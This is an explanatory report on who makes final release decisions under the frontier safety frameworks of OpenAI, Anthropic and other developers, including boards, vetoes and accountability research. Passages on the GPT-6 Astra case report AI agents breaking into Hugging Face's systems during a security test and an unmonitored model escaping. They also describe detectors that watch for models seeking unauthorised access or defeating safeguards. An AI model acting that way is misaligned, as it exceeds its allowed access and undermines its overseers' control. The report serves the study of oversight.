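# Chief Executives as Final Decision-Makers on Frontier AI Safety

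## How a safety decision reaches the chief executive

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to customers. A model could cause severe harm by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or by doing damage that nobody asked for. At some of these companies, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one other officer.

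A go/no-go decision determines whether a model's training, internal use or release goes ahead. Whoever can make it without anyone else's consent has final authority, even if others may overturn it later. Developers set out the procedure in a frontier safety framework, which contains published rules for assessing severe risks from their most capable models and deciding how to respond.

### Where the frameworks came from

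Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is the research organisation that introduced the concept that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework.

The core of the idea was a promise that the developer would put stronger safeguards in place or stop if a model reached a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes the strict version in Anthropic's first policy, under which the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

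In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, of which nine included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all drew on the companies' frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still write it themselves.

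### From test to release

Suppose a company has trained a model with more knowledge of biology than any it has built before. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), which specifies each hand-off. OpenAI was still applying that version in September 2026, although it had said in August that it would revise it. Other developers go through similar steps under other names, and different people make the final decision.

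OpenAI first runs automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order slower work, such as trials with human experts or laboratory studies. Staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders who review the evidence on risk.

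The SAG compares the report with the capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. If the model falls short of both, the SAG may recommend no further action and the rest of the path is short. Say that it reaches High. OpenAI may then not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. (A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not the company means to sell it.)

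To choose safeguards, the company lists the plausible ways the harm could occur, matches each with protections, and decides how to measure whether each protection works. For the biology model, that might mean training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for users who get round the refusals, and giving fuller access only to laboratories the company has vetted. A separate set of protections covers cases where the model itself causes harm without a malicious user. The company records all of this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

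Besides both reports, the SAG considers comparable models from other developers and how well those developers protect them. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose additional safeguards or a different kind of release. The SAG sends its recommendation and reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, a rule OpenAI included expressly so that the group could not block a decision by delaying it.

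The assumptions behind a decision to release a model still need to be monitored after release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the company records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A serious incident, or further training that changes the model's capabilities, can reopen the assessment. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether its report on each one needs an update.

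Someone also has to make safety decisions before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections, and the case of GPT-6 Astra shows why. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for the model. OpenAI was also dealing with an incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and a hold on the largest planned run,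 which restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

Outsiders can follow most of the steps in that sequence, but the last one is harder to see because OpenAI used "we" in its 1 September announcement and named neither the SAG nor the chief executive.

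### Why no test result settles the matter

Dangerous-capability tests mostly use safer tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, such as building a pathogen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes a test in which the model had to predict how small mutations would change the behaviour of a well-studied human protein. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, OpenAI set the warning line for Critical ability at 0.60, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that the line was difficult to set. Astra scored 0.40, which would have counted as a warning if the line had been 0.35.

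Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. Astra got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the score was too high because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled. Users may also get more out of a model than its testers did, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

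Better tests would narrow these uncertainties, and a model that does badly on every biology test leaves little to argue about. But even perfect measurements would not always settle whether a model is safe enough, because "sufficiently minimize" does not specify a number. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, against 59% for its predecessor. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many people will try, what the other layers of protection catch, how bad a success would be, and how much the model helps people defending computer systems.

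The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that risk estimates in nuclear engineering often rest on historical failure rates of components, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) acknowledges that the company's assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) goes further and requires the company to set out whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks, a judgment on which two people could disagree even if they agreed on every risk score.

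They could also disagree about what to compare the model with, a choice that evidence can inform but not settle. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021. The other is the world as it is now, including rival models. The marginal risk argument, that a model adds little danger if competitors' models already pose the same danger, relies on this second baseline. A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds only a little risk but the total keeps rising.

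*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparative review from December 2025, found that developers keep discretion at the key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. With this much left to discretion, a person has to make the decision, and it matters much more who signs off than it would if a score decided.

### Who can remove whom

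A chief executive runs a company, which includes hiring its senior staff, dividing up its money and deciding what it sells. The board of directors oversees the chief executive. Its members meet periodically, approve the largest decisions, and can vote to appoint or dismiss the chief executive, who is often a director as well. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that the board gives a particular job, such as checking the accounts or overseeing safety. It has only the powers that the board or the company's founding documents give it.

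Shareholders own the company and can ordinarily elect and remove its directors. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, who can dismiss the rest of the staff. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide the elections alone. That does not require owning most of the company, because some companies issue a class of shares with ten votes each and keep it for the founders. When the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, the directors who could dismiss the chief executive keep their own seats only as long as the chief executive wants them there.

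A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. This form does not by itself change who elects the directors or whom they can dismiss. Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, separately gave the power to appoint a majority of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind is a unit of a larger company, so its chief executive also has superiors in the parent company.

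### Five powers over a release

Accounts of AI governance often use "oversight" for several powers that work quite differently.

| Power | What its holder can do | Holder in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Recommend a course that the decider may reject | Safety Advisory Group |
| To decide | Say yes or no, and accept the residual risk | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates |
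| To veto beforehand | Stop a release by refusing consent | Nobody |
| To reverse afterward | Overturn a decision that management has made | Board of directors |
| To dismiss the decider | Replace the chief executive | Not part of the framework; an ordinary power of the board |

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, a power close to a veto. But the decision-making appendix of the 2025 framework mentions only that the committee can review decisions and require information.

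In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to end its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This would turn the SAG's advice into a veto, and the chief executive would no longer have final authority over releases. The practical effect is less clear. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decline to reappoint members when their one-year terms end, which weakens the veto.

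A veto and a reversal right differ in what happens if the board doesn't act. An undecided, badly informed or slow board holds back a release that needs its consent, but lets through one that it can only reverse. To reverse a decision, the directors must learn of it, then get enough evidence to doubt it and gather a majority, and by that time customers may be using the model. The company can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it has published for anyone to copy.

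Dismissal is the bluntest of the five because it changes who makes future decisions, while the decision already made stands until somebody reverses it. The prospect of dismissal may still make a chief executive more careful, but only if the directors would dismiss someone over a single model and they, not the chief executive, control who sits on the board.

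## Who has the final say in each developer's framework

OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to one person, while Anthropic's gives it to both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic also needs the consent of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but only when the marginal risk argument plays a major role in its decision to go ahead.

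| Power | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | In-house experts and other staff; usually outside experts too | Same |
| Decides | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO, with approval from the board and the LTBT |
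| Can veto beforehand | Nobody | Apparently either officer | Also the board and the LTBT |
| Can reverse | Board | No provision | No provision |
| Only informed | Employees, on request | Board and LTBT; at least 200 employees see the full report | At least 200 employees |

Neither framework takes away a board's ordinary powers, so Anthropic's directors could still overrule or dismiss their chief executive. But only OpenAI's framework explicitly provides for overruling the chief executive's decisions.

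### One decider at OpenAI

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive to delegate the final decision to anyone. The delegate doesn't need safety expertise or independence from the product side of the company, and OpenAI doesn't promise to announce who made a particular decision.

The SAG itself decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear, approves the accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and can ask for slower and more thorough testing. The power over scope matters most because a model outside the framework skips the review. If the SAG's members disagree, its chair decides what the group recommends, so a chief executive may receive a single recommendation from a divided group.

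OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The framework sets no deadline for doing so and doesn't require the chief executive to notify the board before a release. OpenAI promises the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", which is less than notice of each decision.

Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results, its reasons for the decision and any other decisive context about the model. It does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation, so if a chief executive overruled the group, outsiders might never learn of it from what the company publishes.

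The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework. The SAG reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same path as a release decision. The board can reverse the result, but its approval isn't required.

The chief executive's authority weakens what looks like the framework's firmest rule. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The chief executive has the final say on whether a proposed standard is good enough, and can also amend the rule. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 under the existing framework, and described the required safeguards in the same announcement. OpenAI broke no promise,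 because it had not committed to the update, but it set the new standard without first publishing a revision of its rules.

The final decision-maker also depends on the quality of the evidence they receive. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, Appendix B makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for resourcing the framework, so the person who accepts the residual risk also controls the budget for measuring it.

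### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

When it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer document also covers smaller disasters, in which a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

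The wider scope doesn't add a new decision-maker. Section 6 makes OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited legally responsible for it in the European Union. The Irish company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but the section doesn't expressly give them the power to stop a release in Europe. For more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the section refers back to Appendix B, where the chief executive is the decision-maker.

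Changes to this document follow a different process from changes to the Preparedness Framework. The SAG, executive leadership and several senior officers, including the general counsel and the heads of security and compliance, can propose them. OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Material changes then go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", so the directors will see them, but it is unclear whether they can vote on them.

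### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Its reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023.

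The announcement covers monitoring and security at length but doesn't identify who makes the final decision, and it doesn't mention the chief executive, the SAG or the board. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations in the new approach but doesn't specify whether they would advise, audit or approve anything.

OpenAI did, however, give staff a limited power to stop work. Under the new monitoring system, automated detectors look for signs that a model is trying to gain unauthorised access, steal data or defeat its safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

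This is a useful form of halt authority because the burden falls on the people who want to continue. However, it applies to an activity that the system has flagged, not to the release of a model. The announcement also doesn't specify who may restart the work. If that decision goes to the chief executive, the teams can only delay the work.

The Hugging Face incident shows why authority below the chief executive might matter. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. The model had not been released, so a careful chief executive making the final decision on release would have acted too late to prevent the mistake.

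By 28 September, OpenAI wanted to go further. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules. Such a requirement would add go/no-go decisions throughout training, and unless OpenAI changes Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate would judge whether each document was good enough.

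The stage-by-stage protections that OpenAI described in November fit that direction, but they don't settle who may decide that they are sufficient.

### Two officers at Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of several models together and appears every three to six months. In-house experts draft it, other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

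The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The feedback lets directors see whether the company's own experts objected.

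Anthropic has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), such as a tie-breaker or a rule that sends a deadlock to the board. The policy seems to require both to approve a plan, which would let either of them block it. Its list of the RSO's duties supports this reading, since it includes "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions".

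The strength of the RSO's veto also depends on how secure the RSO's job is. Anthropic describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". The policy doesn't set a fixed term, specify who appoints the officer, or require the board's consent for a dismissal. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, a refusal may last only until a more agreeable person takes the post. An RSO with a strong reputation inside the company would be harder to remove, but that protection wouldn't come from the policy.

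Staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. This channel is for violations of the policy, and two officers can disagree about whether a risk is worth taking without either of them violating it.

A second gap arises between Risk Reports, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every model. It must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of it. The chief executive and RSO must approve Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't expressly require them to approve these separate analyses. The clearest remaining check is the RSO's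 general duty to approve relevant decisions. The next Risk Report must discuss how Anthropic made its decisions about internal models in the meantime, and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

Outside review also tends to come after the decision. When a full external review takes place, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company is working towards finishing the review before the board and trustees consider the report. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the LTBT has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

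The RSO role dates from the first version of the policy, as GovAI noted, but the two officers have more discretion now than they did under that version's pause commitment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own. The officers now decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which leaves them much more room for judgment than deciding whether the required safeguards are ready.

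In one of those recommendations, Anthropic says that once AI systems can automate AI research, developers will probably need controls that prevent employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on internal use. These controls would restrict what a chief executive could do with a powerful model inside the company, but wouldn't affect the chief executive's role in approving it.

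Anthropic's chief executive has less control over safety rules than OpenAI's does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two officers therefore can't change a rule on their own if it blocks a release.

Although the board approves changes to the policy, Anthropic put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The changes strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT its powers over outside review. Version 3.4 reduced the number of people entitled to the full Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. As a result, fewer employees can check the two officers'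 reasoning against all the evidence.

### When a rival's model affects the decision

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most when a competitor has already released a dangerous model. Suppose a rival sells a poorly safeguarded model that helps novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI or Anthropic has a model with similar abilities and wants to release it with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise use.

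OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the framework doesn't require the board's approval.

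If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's case rests "partly" on marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the report.

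That is the only point in either framework where people outside management must agree before the company goes ahead. Anthropic weakens this requirement by giving no test for when a partial role becomes a major one. The RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, so one of the two officers whose power the rule limits probably decides whether it applies. The board and the LTBT could dispute that judgment when the report reaches them, but the officers would already have made their decision.

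OpenAI's version also has an advantage, because it sets a minimum level of safeguards. A chief executive who merely matched a reckless competitor would violate the condition that OpenAI stay more protective. Anthropic's approval clause involves more decision-makers but doesn't specify what level of safeguards they should require. Combining the two would be stronger than either alone, since OpenAI's chief executive currently judges whether OpenAI has met its own conditions.

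### Executives and councils at other developers

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did not name their chief executives as the final decision-makers in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Microsoft gave the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Amazon left it to "senior leadership", after a report to the head of the team developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Meta referred to a leadership team that could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

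When a model reached a warning level, Google relied on internal councils, including Google DeepMind's own safety councils, to review and approve the company's response. A council spreads the decision among several people, at least formally. But they all work for the company, and a senior executive may still be able to overrule them.

xAI took a different approach in its risk management framework of August 2025. It planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk. This makes it clearer who should fix a problem, but it doesn't settle who decides whether to release a model when the problem remains.

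These rules are from the companies' 2025 frameworks. The current wording may differ, because Google had reached version 3.1 of its framework by April 2026 and Meta has since adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. An outsider cannot tell from a phrase such as "senior leadership" in the 2025 texts whether a committee votes or a chief executive listens to colleagues and then decides alone.

### What a grade for a framework measures

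In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The governance criteria included whether a company had defined how it makes go/no-go decisions and whether it had an executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk.

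The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but even the best available clauses fell well short of the researchers' criteria.

A decision rule could get a high mark for clarity without being a good check. OpenAI's Appendix B is unusually clear that one person decides. Readers can confirm from Anthropic's policy that the company has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but not whether that officer has ever refused a release or could do so and keep the job.

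Grades of documents can also be unfair to a company that has a strong internal committee but never describes it in public, because the company would lose marks for the omission. The scores go out of date quickly too. Anthropic replaced the text of its framework less than three months after SaferAI graded it.

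## The reasons for giving one executive the decision

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision but doesn't explain why. It comes closest to a reason where it lets leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so that the group cannot "filibuster". In November 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the decision as belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or his designee.

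Supporters of this arrangement can argue that one person is easier to hold accountable than a committee and can act faster. They can also argue that only the chief executive sees the whole company, and that anyone else with the power to block a release would use it too often. Most of the evidence on these arguments comes from research on other kinds of organisation.

### One person to hold accountable

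Suppose a newly released model helps a terrorist group make a pathogen. Everyone knows whom to question, dismiss or sue if the chief executive approved the release, whereas each member of a committee of nine could blame the other eight. Knowing this beforehand gives the chief executive a strong reason to read the Safeguards Report closely. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe mutual fund managers who, by contrast, stay close to the consensus because they believe "they can't fire all of us".

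SaferAI's graders also wanted companies to name the individuals responsible for risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they gave one company 90% for its governance board of four senior officers and 0% for risk owners, because its framework didn't mention any. But a risk owner is responsible only for a particular risk, and the graders wanted a management committee as well. Their criteria support naming the people responsible, which a company can do without giving one of them the final say on everything.

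### How people act in groups

The best-known experiment on shared responsibility involved a staged medical emergency. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. One of the other voices was a recording of someone who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students believed that they alone could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people could too. They could not talk to one another.

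By the time the victim's voice cut off, about two minutes into the speech during which the seizure began, 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help. The figure was 62% among those who thought there was one other listener and 31% among those who thought there were four. All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided rather than indifferent. They argued that the presence of others spreads both responsibility and blame, so one person's share of the blame may be "slight or nonexistent".

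The victim's chances of getting help fell much less than these percentages suggest. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of acting, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for a lone listener. But help came later. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a single listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. A release committee would keep much of the benefit of having several people who could act if any member could raise an effective alarm, but would lose it if the committee acted only on a majority vote.

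The three main groups contained only 52 students, and later research is more mixed. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a meta-analysis found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where having others present can even make people more likely to step in. Security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded bystanders intervening in about nine out of ten incidents of public aggression. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* adds that larger groups that coordinated were better at calming such incidents.

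A Spanish study, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, gave 1,558 people a scenario in which they witnessed, either alone or with others, a man's violence against his partner. The presence of other witnesses slightly lowered their rating of a bystander's responsibility, from 5.45 to 5.14, but made no significant difference to their willingness to call the police or help the victim.

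A risky model release may still resemble the situations in which the bystander effect is strongest. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports that the presence of others matters less when people see danger, when the perpetrator is present, and when stepping in could get them hurt. A committee reviewing test scores sees no victim, and a member who objects risks embarrassment or a damaged career rather than injury.

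But committee members can talk to one another and know that the decision is their job. None of these studies tested a group with a formal duty to decide. A company could also make each member record a vote and the reasons for it, which would restore much of the individual blame without giving one person all the power.

### Accountable to whom

A named decision-maker is accountable only if somebody can impose consequences. Tetlock and Mellers define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. OpenAI's framework states who decides but sets no penalty for a chief executive who accepts too much risk, so the only sanction left is dismissal by the board. Dismissal would come too late for the victims of the disasters these frameworks cover, so the prospect of blame has to improve the decision beforehand.

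In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, proposes that whenever a pause is overridden, the decision-maker be identified and the reasons recorded before the release. If management bypasses a safeguard, Sharma wants the responsible board committee to be told promptly and clear consequences to follow.

Even then, having to answer to someone doesn't reliably make people wiser. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to improve it, people must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves,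 respect the audience without knowing its views, and be under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. It also helps if they think the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy.

Under these conditions, people try to anticipate reasonable objections. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. If they have already committed to a position, they put their effort into defending it.

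A chief executive who answers to investors meets the first condition, since they know in advance that they will have to explain the company's results. It is less clear that they meet the others. Investors' views are largely known, because most want growth and products that arrive on time. Investors would also want to avoid a catastrophe that destroyed the company, but few have the evidence or expertise to judge whether a model could cause one.

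Past commitments are a problem too. Sharma describes a chief executive who faces a delay after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. Holding the model back would then break a promise, and it would be easier to find reasons why the safeguards are good enough. Outside safety experts might be a better-informed audience, but they would help only if the chief executive respects them. Lerner and Tetlock warned that people who consider an audience illegitimate may assert their own views even more strongly.

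It also matters whether the audience judges the result or how the person reached the decision. Laboratory studies have mostly favoured judging the method, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). A longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues), supports judging the result. It randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The accountable forecasters did better than the others, and holding people accountable for accuracy made their forecasts more accurate.

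This supports holding one executive responsible for results, but only if the results become known. Forecasters in a tournament find out whether they were right, whereas a chief executive who withholds a dangerous model never sees the attack that the decision prevented. Investors do see the lost sales. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar problem in intelligence work, where a sound warning can look wrong afterwards because policymakers acted on it.

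Judging the chief executive on procedure would avoid this problem but create another. In laboratory studies, participants usually don't know which procedures their judges prefer, so they think broadly. Patil and colleagues point out that real organisations have well-known approved procedures, which people may follow mainly to look reasonable. A chief executive could collect every report that a safety framework requires and still make a poor decision.

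One compromise comes from finance, where Tetlock and Mellers describe firms whose employees can earn large rewards by taking risks within set limits, but can lose their jobs for making "too much money" by exceeding them. An AI company could likewise penalise a chief executive for skipping a safeguard even if the release went well. Someone other than the chief executive would have to set the limits, but OpenAI currently lets its chief executive decide on changes to its framework.

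### Speed

A security breach can spread within hours, while most directors have other jobs and meet only periodically. Launches can also be urgent, because a rival may release a similar model first or a customer may be waiting. A chief executive is always available and doesn't need a majority to act. The delays in Darley and Latané's groups give this argument some experimental support, and Tetlock told Beck that answering to too many people at once can cause "analysis paralysis".

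OpenAI's framework has two rules that address speed. Under one, if a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask for a fast-track review, and the SAG's chair should work with leadership on an immediate response. The other, the rule against filibusters, applies to any decision, so it lets leadership approve a release quickly as well as stop one.

Speed is a much better reason to give one executive the power to stop than the power to approve. A mistaken pause loses the company some revenue and computing time, whereas a mistaken release could cause harm that nobody can undo, especially if the company has published the model's weights. The lone students in Darley and Latané's experiment were quick to raise an alarm, which is more like stopping than approving. A company also doesn't need to reserve the power to stop for its chief executive. OpenAI's technical teams, for example,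 are expected to pause suspicious activity themselves under the company's 2026 rule on security alerts.

Some approvals are urgent. A released model may need a fix, or people defending computer networks may need early access to a model that can find flaws in their software. A company could give its chief executive a narrow emergency power for these cases.

Ordinary launches leave more time, because the company knows when its test results are due and can schedule a board meeting around them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, which was long enough for directors to meet. Sharma also recommends that a company's finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch, and a company that has budgeted for a delay has less need to approve it quickly.

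### Seeing the whole company

The chief executive hears from people who each know part of what a release decision depends on. Biologists can estimate how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, and security staff can estimate how easily someone could steal the model. Others know what customers would do with it, how much computing power a delay would waste, and what rivals are about to release. None of them is well placed to decide whether a month of extra testing would be better than an immediate release to a few vetted users.

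The case for giving one executive the decision is hard to dismiss because accepting residual risk is only partly a technical judgment. Anthropic's policy requires deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and expertise in biological weapons doesn't qualify someone to do that. A company that looked only at danger might also overlook the harm of withholding a useful model.

But a chief executive who has all the information also knows the sales forecast and the rival's launch date, and these can influence how bad the safety evidence looks. Accountability may not correct for this. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that holding people accountable for their methods or results did not significantly improve their moral judgments. In an earlier experiment, *Do the Right Thing*, managers made predictions by combining their own judgment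 with the available research. Accountability changed how much weight they gave to each, but the effect differed between departments.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, raised a related concern about the directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its commercial company. She told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The concern applies at least as much to the chief executive.

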